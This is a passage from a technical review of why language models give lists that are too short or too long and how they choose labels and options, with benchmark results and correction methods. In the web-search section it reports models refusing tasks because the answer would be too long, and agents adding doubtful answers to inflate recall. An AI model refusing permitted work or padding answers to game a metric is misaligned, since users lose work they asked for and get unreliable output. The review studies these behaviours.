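The weight α, which they set to 0.4, can change the best list length even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose exactly one of two candidate answers is correct, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Giving only the likelier one earns 0.82 on average. Giving both has an F1 of 2/3, which earns 0.87 if α is 0.4 but 0.67 if α is 1. The model should therefore give both answers when α is 0.4 and only the likelier one when α is 1.

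Despite this encouragement to give extra answers, the trained 7B model gave only 1.45 answers per question on AmbigQA, where questions have 2.1 correct answers on average. This is possibly because 81% of its training questions had only one reference answer. The model may also have failed to find the other answers.

### How far data and objective can be separated

In the formula p(n) ∝ p_ref(n) exp(r(n)/β), the reference probabilities come from the base model and its supervised training data. The reward usually comes from people's choices, and developers set β. Adding 500 biased pairs changes the reward without changing the formula, so the resulting bias could count as an effect of either the data or the objective. The distinction is even harder to draw in DPO, because the preference pairs take the place of a reward model.

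A reward that a program calculates also depends on data if the program needs reference answers. For comparison, *A²Search* trained a model on the same questions with only the original reference answer for each. Because these references were incomplete, a second valid answer counted as wrong, and the model learned to give just one.

Experiments can still vary one part while holding the others fixed, as the comparison of DPO versions did. But they cannot always separate the data's share of a bias from the objective's, because their effects multiply. In the example of annotators who chose structured answers 65.5% of the time, a model that started with lists in half its answers would end up using them in 65.5% if β were 1, and in 96% if β were 0.2. The preference in the data is the same in both cases, but β, which is part of the objective, determines how much training amplifies it.

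## What happens in tasks that need every correct answer?

In several recent tests of tasks that need every correct answer, language models left out correct items more often than they added incorrect ones. Much of this happened because the models lacked the facts or could not find them, but they still omitted some items when researchers put the facts in the prompt. Under some scoring rules, a short list can also be the best answer available.

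### The best list length depends on the scoring

Suppose a question has ten correct answers and a model has twelve candidates. Four of the candidates have a 90% chance of being right, four have a 50% chance and four have a 20% chance. If the model lists n candidates whose probabilities add up to s, it gets s items right on average, so its expected F1 is 2s / (n + 10).

| Candidates listed | Correct items expected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
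|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 4 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The best 8 | 5.6 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| All 12 | 6.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The list of four has the highest precision, the list of twelve has the highest recall, and the list of eight has the highest F1. The list of eight is two items shorter than the correct answer, but adding more candidates would lower its F1.

In general, an item is worth including when its probability of being right is more than half the best achievable F1. Here the best achievable F1 is 0.62, so the threshold is 0.31 and the list should include the 50% candidates but not the 20% candidates.

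To see why, let F* be the best expected F1 and g the number of correct answers. No list can beat F*, so 2s ≤ F*(n + g) for every list. Moving the terms that depend on the list to one side gives

Σ (pᵢ − F*/2) ≤ F*g/2

where pᵢ is the probability that listed item i is right. The best list makes the two sides equal, so it makes the sum on the left as large as possible. It does this by including every candidate with a probability above F*/2 and leaving out every candidate below it. The rule is exact when g is known, as it is here, and approximate when the number of correct answers is itself uncertain.

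The threshold is therefore higher when the model can identify the correct answers more reliably. A user who minds false items more than missing ones would want a higher threshold than the one that maximizes F1. A model that applied such a threshold would write short lists because it left out uncertain items, even if it had no tendency to stop at a particular length.

The example also shows how several causes can shorten the same list. The list of eight omits 4.4 correct answers on average. Of these, 3.6 are not among the model's candidates, so continuing the list would not add them. The other 0.8 are among the doubtful candidates that the model was right to leave out under F1. If the model stopped after four items, it would omit two more correct answers, and only those two would be missing because it stopped too early.

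### Missing facts and early stopping

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran measured how much missing knowledge matters in *ListQA*, their benchmark of list questions. They gave nine tuned models the Wikipedia page behind each question and kept the instructions and scoring the same. The table gives F1, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | From memory | With the page | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
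| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |

These five include the smallest and largest gains of the nine. The models clearly scored low from memory mainly because they didn't know the facts. Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini without the page and higher with it, so it seems to have known fewer of the facts but been at least as good at assembling them.

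Even with the page, small models had trouble assembling answers. Ministral 3 3B scored 43.7% on questions that asked only for names and 28.7% on those that also asked for details about each item. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.0% and 82.8%, respectively.

This experiment does not fully separate missing knowledge from early stopping. The page shows the model both the items and where the table of candidates ends, so a model that stops early when recalling facts from memory might not do so when reading down a table. F1 also combines omissions with wrong items, so the 15 points that Claude Opus 4.6 still lost could come from either.

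Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found that the length of the correct answer had only a modest effect on scores. If models usually stopped at four items whatever the question, their recall should fall noticeably as the correct answers got longer. The modest effect is some evidence against a strong habit of stopping at four, although the benchmark's correct answers are all fairly short.

Models also leave out answers when a question has only two. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Models had to answer from memory and received full credit only for giving both accounts. Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave both on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. On the remaining 2.4%, it gave neither or included a wrong answer.

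Two patterns suggest that many models had not learned the second account. The share of questions on which Qwen3.5 models gave both accounts rose from 1.7% for the smallest model to 32.3% for the largest. Models were also more likely to give both when the less common account appeared in more web documents.

The scoring may have discouraged second answers too. If a model gave one correct date and one wrong date, Pan and colleagues counted the whole answer as a failure. A model that could recall the second date only unreliably could therefore score better by leaving it out. Asking models afterwards whether they recognised the missing account would help distinguish facts they no longer had from facts they had but left out.

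### When the evidence is already in the prompt

*QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about company events reported in 22,984 news articles. One question asks which firms were announced as buyers in mergers or acquisitions in both 2012 and 2022. The reference answer lists two firms, Amgen and Carlyle.

The researchers compared several ways of getting evidence from the articles to a model:

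- **Supplied evidence** put the articles that support the reference answer straight into the prompt.
- **Single search** retrieved the 30 most relevant passages.
- **Repeated search** let the model search up to five times.
- **Graph summaries** organised the articles into a network of firms and events, with written summaries. The model used either the part of the network near the firms in question or all of it.
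- **Database** used a model to extract events from every article into a database, then ran a fixed query for each type of question.

Qwen3.6 27B wrote the final answers in every system except the database. The table covers the 735 questions whose answers are lists. All figures except the length ratios are percentages.

| System | Recall | Median length ratio | More than twice the reference length | Empty |
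|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | 52.2 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| Single search | 25.2 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| Repeated search | 23.9 | 0.25 | 10.7 | 48.8 |
| Graph summaries, nearby | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 90.2 |
| Graph summaries, all | 3.8 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 61.4 |
| Database | 37.9 | 1.75 | 41.9 | 11.8 |
| No articles | 0.6 | 0.00 | 9.9 | 59.3 |

Whenever the language model wrote the list, the median answer was shorter than the reference, and at most 11% of answers were more than twice as long as the reference. Even when the prompt included the right articles, the median list was only two-thirds as long as the reference, so missing facts cannot explain the whole shortfall.

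Early stopping does not explain most of the rest either. With the evidence supplied, the model failed on 570 of the 735 questions, and Zhang and colleagues sorted these failures by their main error:

- In 190 cases (33%), the model cited the right article but got a detail wrong, for example by reporting a completed acquisition as a newly announced one.
- In 152 cases (27%), it gave a partial list with no sign of having misread an article.
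- In 126 cases (22%), it gave an empty answer.
- In 102 cases (18%), it got the date wrong, often by giving the article's date instead of the event's.

The 152 partial lists best fit the explanation that the model stopped early. Most of the empty answers came from questions that required finding firms common to two sets, like the one about buyers in 2012 and 2022. The model returned nothing on 83 of these 91 questions. It was much better at listing one set, with a recall of 83% on questions such as which firms first sold shares to the public in a given year. Its difficulty was therefore in combining the sets. Two DeepSeek models did no better on the two-set questions.

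The low rate of overlong lists with supplied evidence is less informative than it looks, because the prompt contained only articles that supported the correct answer and so offered few wrong candidates to add. When the model searched repeatedly, it saw more irrelevant material, and the rate rose to 10.7%. The measure also leaves out lists that are moderately too long, such as a list of seven items when the reference has four.

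Only the database usually returned lists that were too long. A database query returns every matching record rather than stopping early. Some of the extra items were correct. For example, on a question about firms that had announced and completed acquisitions in 2013, the database returned Trimble, which had done both but was missing from the reference.

### Searching the web for a complete answer

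A model that can search the web must also decide when to stop searching. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 tasks that each required a table of facts from the web. One task was to list the date, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows.

The best system in *WideSearch* produced a perfect table in 5.1% of attempts. It used OpenAI's o3 to divide each task among several agents, which are models that can search and read web pages by themselves. People working alone succeeded on 20% of a sample of the tasks. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), whose tasks also require long chains of reasoning, reports an average success rate of 2.39%. The models in *WideSearch* date from mid-2025, so its success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

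A failed table is also weak evidence that the agent stopped early. The English tasks required 939 facts on average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each fact right, and independent errors, would produce a perfect table of that size only 39% of the time.

In the partial scores, Wong and colleagues found that recall was well below precision in every group of tasks, which suggests that the tables tended to have too few rows.

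Some agents stopped looking too soon. When a first search failed, they often answered with whatever they had instead of trying different search terms. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 ran about 8 searches and opened 3 web pages per task, while people consulted 44 pages. Some models refused a task because the answer would be too long for one reply.

More searching helped only moderately. When Claude Sonnet 4 divided the work among several agents, they ran 28 searches and opened 12 pages per task, and F1 for complete rows rose from 31.7% to 38.5%. Agents also planned their searches badly and misread pages, so extra searches alone would not have completed most tables.

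Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 on each task 128 times and kept its best score. F1 for individual facts approached 80%, but the model produced at least one perfect table for fewer than 20% of tasks.

Search agents can also list too much. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions that require extensive searching, most of them designed to test whether an agent can compile a complete list. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The researchers report that leading agents sometimes stopped too early and sometimes added doubtful answers to raise their recall. An agent that adds doubtful answers might say "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup.

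The benchmark sorts answers into four groups: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extra items. An answer that omits one correct item and adds a wrong one counts as partially correct, so the share of answers in the "correct with extra items" group understates how often agents add wrong items.

Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent has to distinguish between an item it has not found yet and one that does not exist. A model choosing from a fixed set of options does not have this problem, because it is given every possible answer.

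### Choosing several labels from a fixed set

Models tend to choose too few answers even when the prompt lists all the options. Xu and colleagues found this in most of the tuned models they tested on multiple-choice questions with several correct options. To find out why, they gave three of the models extra help and measured how often each selected every correct option and no others.

With the ordinary prompt, the three models' average score was 33.0%. Telling them how many options were correct raised the score to 54.0%, while precision hardly changed. Turning each question into several questions with one correct option each raised the score from 33.0% to 45.5%, even though a model had to get all of them right to receive credit. The models could therefore recognise many of the options they had left out. Telling them only the average number of correct options across the whole test lowered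 the score from 33.0% to 27.3%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models select too few options because their training and testing mostly involve questions with one correct answer. They did not test this explanation. People without expert knowledge also selected too few options, by 0.60 on average, so the error is not specific to language models or to instruction tuning.

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined models' probabilities to study how they choose several labels. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models labeled emotions in tweets and online comments, labeled moral values in Reddit posts, and said what was in a box after a series of moves. Each prompt contained ten solved examples.

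When several labels were correct, the models usually gave nearly all the probability to one label, wrote it, then gave nearly all the probability to another. For a tweet that is both angry and sad, this means favoring either "anger" or "sadness" for the first label rather than dividing the probability between them. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in tuned ones. On tweets, the top label typically had a probability of about 40% in the small base model and close to 100% in the large tuned one.

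A model with sharper probabilities can still list several labels, because it can give "anger" 99% at the first step and "sadness" 99% at the second. But sharper probabilities make the full set of labels hard to predict from the first step. On tweets, the label with the second-highest probability was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When it was not next, it usually never appeared.

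It was also hard to tell from the probabilities when a model would stop, because they were much the same before the last label as before earlier ones. The main exception was when base models labeled moral values. In that case, the second-ranked label had a noticeably higher probability when more labels were to come.

Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities of the labels with one another, not with the probability of ending the list, so this result does not show that the models stopped at random. In their answer format, a model ends its list by writing a closing bracket instead of a comma after a label. The probability of the bracket at that point might have been a much better signal.

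As the share of prompt examples with several labels rose, the share of the models' answers with several labels rose at roughly the same rate. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the models' training used single labels.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects on how well a model's later labels could be predicted from its activations at the first label. Ma and colleagues trained linear probes to make these predictions. On moral values, the probes' F1 rose from 0.04 for the large base model to 0.55 for its tuned version, but fell from 0.21 to 0.07 in the smaller pair. The study doesn't show whether tuned models chose fewer labels than base models.

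### Better probabilities without better lists

Ma and colleagues then tried to get better probabilities for whole sets of labels. Their target was the share of human annotators who had chosen each label, so that a label chosen by two of three annotators should have a probability of about 67%. They compared several methods:

- **Highest probability** takes the highest probability that each label reached at any step of the model's answer.
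- **Separate questions** asks the model about each label by itself.
- **Pairs** asks which of two labels fits better, for every pair, and combines the results.
- **Fine-tuning** trains Llama 3 or the older model BERT on the task.

The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter tuned Llama on online comments (emotions) and Reddit posts (moral values), along with the two fine-tuned models. Log loss penalises confident errors, so lower is better.

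| Method | Emotions, F1 | Moral values, F1 | Emotions, log loss | Moral values, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own list | 0.39 | 0.59 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| Highest probability | 0.39 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Separate questions | 0.43 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Pairs | 0.41 | 0.41 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.64 | 0.82 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Taking the highest probability greatly reduced log loss but hardly changed F1. The model's own list has a high log loss partly because every label is scored as almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, so each correct label it omits adds a large penalty. Replacing those extremes with graded probabilities lowers the loss even if the chosen labels stay much the same.

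Asking about each label in a separate question raised F1 on emotions but lowered it on moral values, and it requires running the model once per label. Each test used only 200 texts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

BERT had the highest F1 on both tasks despite being much smaller. It gives each label its own probability, so it does not have to generate the labels in sequence or predict when to stop. Training on the task accounts for much of BERT's advantage over the methods that were not trained on it, but BERT also beat the fine-tuned Llama.

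### When several options are right, or none

A model may also assume that a question has exactly one correct answer. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested five tuned models on 450 multiple-choice questions. A third had one correct option, a third had several, and a third had none because the researchers had removed the correct option. The table shows percent accuracy with their standard prompt, which was meant to cover all three cases.

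| Model | One right | None right | Several right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.9 | 18.2 | 2.9 |

The contrast was clearest in GPT-4o and Gemini, which answered most of the ordinary questions correctly but usually chose an option when none was right and almost never identified questions with several correct options.

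Claude's results are harder to interpret because its accuracy on questions with one correct option was 12.7% with the standard prompt but 88.7% with a less detailed one. This gap suggests that the standard prompt changed the form of Claude's answers, or how the researchers scored them, more than its ability to find the correct option.

Prompt wording also seems to matter for questions with several correct options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected exactly the right set on 37.8% of the questions in Xu and colleagues' test, compared with 3.3% here. The two tests used different questions, but Xu and colleagues also told the models that every question had at least two correct options.

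Hints could change which kind of answer a model preferred without making it better at telling when that kind was correct. When the prompt suggested that no option was right, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 12% to 100% on questions with no correct option but fell from 62% to 11% on questions with one. Ling and colleagues tested no base models, so the preference for a single answer could have come from the original training, from tuning or from the prompt.

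## Which corrections work?

Corrections for label bias often make a model choose labels more evenly, and some also raise accuracy. Corrections for list length mostly reduce the number of missing items but add wrong ones. The evidence on labels comes largely from 2023 models, while the tests on lists used models from 2026.

### Dividing out the label prior

Suppose a model that labels film reviews leans towards "positive". To estimate this lean, a researcher replaces the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30, although nothing in the input favours either. These figures are an estimate of the model's label prior, written p̂(y). The correction divides each probability by the prior and rescales the results to sum to 1:

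q(y | x) = [p(y | x) / p̂(y)] / Σ [p(y′ | x) / p̂(y′)]

If the model then gives a real review 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative", dividing by 0.70 and 0.30 gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes to "negative". A review needs an original "positive" probability above 0.70 to count as positive.

The arithmetic is easy, but a good estimate of the prior is harder to get. Reif and Schwartz compared three ways of estimating it on their 279 classification tasks:

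- **Contextual calibration**, the method from *Calibrate Before Use*, uses inputs without content, such as "N/A" and an empty string.
- **Domain-context calibration** uses 20 strings of random words taken from the task's own texts.
- **Leave-one-out calibration**, which Reif and Schwartz designed, uses the solved examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, asks the model to label it using the rest, and repeats this for every example. Removing the example stops the model from copying its label.

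On Llama 2, contextual calibration hardly improved accuracy and made the tuned models considerably more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that tuned models rarely see nonsense inputs during training, so their answers to such inputs are a poor guide to their usual behaviour.

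With 8 or 16 examples, leave-one-out calibration gave higher accuracy and less bias than either older method, including on tuned models, though some bias remained. With four examples, it was often only about as good as the best alternative. The method needs one extra run per example, done once for each prompt.

### When the prior is correct

A calibration method can treat a real difference in label frequency as bias. Suppose a prompt contains six negative reviews and two positive ones, and an unbiased model always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its average probability for "negative" is (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.70, which looks like a preference for that label. Reif and Schwartz avoid this by averaging within each label first. The model's average probability for "negative" is 0.9 on the negative reviews and 0.1 on the positive ones. These average to 0.5, so the method makes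 no correction.

This protects the estimate, but dividing out the prior can still remove useful information. In the earlier example of security alerts, a model whose prior matched the true mix labeled every alert routine and was right 80% of the time. Dividing out its prior would make it label each alert by its clue alone, and its accuracy would fall to 75%. It would catch three quarters of the urgent alerts instead of none, but 57% of the alerts it labeled urgent would be routine.

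Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed alert does. If developers know the true share of each label, they can multiply the corrected probabilities by those shares and rescale. This replaces the model's prior with the right one and helps most when the mix of labels has changed since training.

### PriDe and option letters

In multiple-choice questions, researchers can estimate the prior from real questions by moving the options. Zheng and colleagues do this in a method called PriDe:

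1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under each letter.
3. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four versions.
4. Turn these averages into probabilities that sum to 1, and average them over the sampled questions. This gives the prior for each letter.
5. Ask every other question once and divide its letter probabilities by the prior.

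The method assumes that the model's preference for a letter and its belief about an option combine as follows:

log P(letter) = log prior(letter) + log belief(option at that letter) + constant

Over the four rotations, each letter labels each option once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for each letter and only the prior differs. The procedure doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

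With a 5% sample, the method takes 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.15 times as many queries as asking every question once. Rotating the options in every question and averaging the four answers takes four times as many queries as asking once. The table shows results on MMLU without examples. Bias is the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct letters, in percentage points, and accuracy is in percent.

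| Model | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, PriDe | Bias, all rotated | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, all rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 23.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 13.5 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 12.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
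| Falcon 40B, tuned | 12.4 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

PriDe removed most of the bias in some models but less than a third of it in the tuned Llama 2 70B, and it made the base version slightly more biased. PriDe's single average prior may fit some models poorly because their letter preference varies from question to question. Rotating the answer options in every question was more reliable and raised accuracy more.

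A prior estimated on one subject usually worked on others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Both methods need the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which is far more expensive.

Removing a letter preference could lower a model's score on a quiz whose correct answers are mostly B or C. Unlike in the case of the security alerts, though, the position of a correct option is unrelated to the subject of the question, so the lost points would not have reflected knowledge.

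### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Asking a model to be fair is simpler but seems to do little. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its bias on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the bias only to 4.5.

Balancing the labels of the examples in a prompt helps mainly when one label would otherwise be nearly absent. Choosing better examples may help more. Reif and Schwartz compared five sets of examples per task. The relative standard deviation of base Llama 2 7B's accuracy across labels (RSD) averaged 0.69 over all sets, but 0.38 over the most accurate set for each task. They picked those sets using the test results, so a developer choosing on separate data would probably see a smaller gain.

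### Stating the number of items

Telling a model the correct number of items helps, as Xu and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. But developers often don't know the number. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested what happens when the stated number is wrong. They gave 558 documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements, to eight open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. Each document contained between zero and six items of the kind requested.

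Some prompts gave the number of items in words. Others put a minimum or maximum in a schema, a machine-readable description of the answer's format. In two conditions, the decoder also enforced the minimum by blocking shorter lists.

The table covers requests for three or five items. The "Too long" column covers only documents with fewer items than requested and gives the percentage of lists that exceeded the true number. The other columns cover all the documents.

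| Request | Too long | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| "Up to" the number, in words | 42.7 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Exactly" the number, in words | 50.9 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Minimum, with a line allowing fewer items | 31.0 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
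| Enforced minimum | 90.1 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Setting a minimum number of items without enforcing it in the decoder made lists longer but did not add correct items. For example, Qwen3.5 9B was asked to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one. It returned that request, a sentence that was not a request, and "Thanks, Alan". When a document contained enough items, the minimum did not lengthen the list or reduce the share of items left out.

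The "up to" correction had the highest F1, although it made more lists exceed the true number. Its F1 was highest because it cut very long lists, which lowered the average number of wrong or redundant entries from 2.40 to 1.59. Recall fell slightly.

Much of the apparent improvement in recall under the two enforced conditions comes from one weak model, Qwen3.5 0.8B. Without a stated number, 54% of its answers to documents with too few items were unreadable, and the researchers scored them as empty lists. Enforcing the format almost eliminated unreadable answers. On the same documents, the other seven models omitted an average of 9.9% of correct items with no stated number, 7.6% with a plain enforced minimum, and 13.4% with an enforced minimum that allowed "N/A".

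Thinking did not prevent padding either. When prompts set a minimum number of items, Barali and Paudel found that turning on thinking raised the share of Qwen3.5 9B's lists that were too long from about 45% to 82%. In most of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document contained too few items.

### Asking again for missing items

A follow-up request can recover missing items, but it can also lead a model to add wrong ones. Software that checks a model's output often sends an invalid answer back to the model with an error message. Barali and Paudel did this when a list was shorter than the stated minimum. Among Qwen3.5 9B's answers to documents with too few items to meet that minimum, 10.0% were too long before the error message and 69.0% after it. Kimi K3's share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeated the false minimum, so this is a harsher test than asking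 whether anything is missing.

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, came closer to that question and measured both precision and recall. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five errors that Song had inserted. In one version, the model reviewed the text, asked questions about it, received answers from a separate session acting as the author, and looked for new errors. In another, the model did a second review with no knowledge of the first.

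| Procedure | Findings per text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second review after questions and answers | 15.2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Second review started afresh | 18.4 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

After the questions and answers, the second review flagged another 0.37 real errors and 3.24 false ones per text, so only about 10% of its new findings were right. Adding an item raises F1 only if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. That threshold was 19% here, well above the accuracy of the new findings.

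Precision drops partly because Song counted repeated findings against the model, but it still falls from 34% to 26% when repeats are ignored. Any real errors in the texts other than the inserted ones would also count as false findings. A second review could still be worthwhile when missing an error would be serious and a person can check the added findings quickly.

Splitting up the source material has a similar trade-off. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that models recovered more items from research papers when they handled one paper at a time, but also added more false ones. With one paper at a time, GPT-5.4 had 72.5% recall and 60.5% precision on one list task.

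### Training on requests with no valid answer

If every training request has something to list, a model may learn to always list something. Adding requests whose right answer is an empty list can correct this. *UniversalNER* (2023) trained a model to find named entities one type at a time and, for each passage, included questions about types that did not occur in it.

Choosing these absent types in proportion to how common they were in the data worked best. It beat training without empty answers by 21.9% and choosing all types equally often by 5.7%. One likely reason is that when all types are chosen equally often, common ones such as "person" rarely appear with an empty answer, so the model can still learn to expect a non-empty answer for them.

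Training on too many empty answers makes a model miss real items. *GLiNER* (2023) compared training an entity-finding model with 0%, 50% and 75% of the entity types absent from the text. With 0%, the model had high recall but marked too many false entities. With 75%, it was more precise but missed more real ones, and 50% gave the best balance. This model does not generate text, so the best share for a chatbot could be different.

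Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, used a different kind of negative example. They trained models to copy out the whole sentence and label every word, with "O" for words outside any entity. In a preliminary test on Flan-T5 Large, switching to this method from training the model to write only the entities raised F1 from 59.0 to 61.8. The rate of wrongly typed entities fell from 16.7% to 14.4%, but the rate of missed entities fell only from 7.8% to 7.5%.

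In this format, the answer ends where the sentence ends, so stopping no longer depends on the model predicting that its list is complete. The small change in missed entities suggests that early stopping was not a major problem in this task. The main drawback is longer answers. Models also sometimes dropped, added or changed words as they copied, so Ding and colleagues had to write a program to match the output to the original sentence.

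### Training models to connect letters with options

Xue and colleagues argue that selection bias persists after fine-tuning because models connect option letters too weakly with what the options say. Their "symbol-binding" training builds this connection in three steps:

1. The model learns to write the correct option's text as well as its letter.
2. The training loss gives extra weight to the letter, especially when the model gives the correct letter a low probability.
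3. The model also sees a wrong answer, made by pairing the text of an incorrect option with a random letter. The loss pushes the probability of this answer below a small threshold.

The table shows the average change in MMLU accuracy when every correct answer moves to the same letter, in percentage points.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 5.6 |
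| Extra weight on the letter | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wrong pairings added | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Adding the option text alone made the 13B model more biased. Most of the final improvement came from putting more weight on the letter, and the wrong pairings added little. Compared with using letters only, the three steps together raised accuracy slightly, from 54.6% to 55.0% for the 7B model and from 59.2% to 60.0% for the 13B model.

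Adding a shuffled copy of each question also reduced the 7B model's bias to 2.7 points. Developers who are already fine-tuning a model can therefore get much the same reduction more simply by adding shuffled copies.

Even a little training on the task can help. Reif and Schwartz used LoRA to fine-tune models on 16 labelled examples per task. Accuracy rose and RSD fell in every setting, but BiasScore increased, meaning the models' average probabilities became less even. Leave-one-out calibration came close to the same accuracy and left less bias on both measures, without changing the model's weights.

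### Choosing a correction

The right correction for a list that is too short can depend on why items are missing. If the model learned them in training but stopped before listing them, asking for more may bring them out. If it never learned them, asking for more makes it more likely to invent items. Giving the model a source that contains the answer helps to distinguish these cases, and is also the best correction when the model never learned the items.

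| Error | Suitable correction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one label whatever the input | Leave-one-out calibration | Can remove a correct prior |
| Prefers an option letter | Rotate the options, or use PriDe to save cost | Rotation costs one run per option; PriDe leaves more bias in some models |
| Overuses the commonest label in its tuning data | Rebalance the training labels | More false alarms for rare labels |
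| Selects too few labels from a fixed set | State the number if known, or ask about each label separately | Separate questions cost more and do not always raise F1 |
| Lists items that a text does not contain | Include empty answers in training, or ask for "up to" a number | Can increase omissions |
| Leaves out facts it cannot recall | Supply a source | A suitable source must exist |
| Stops before listing items it knows | Ask again, then check every addition | Most additions may be wrong |
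| Miscounts a short list | Number the items before giving the total | Longer answers |
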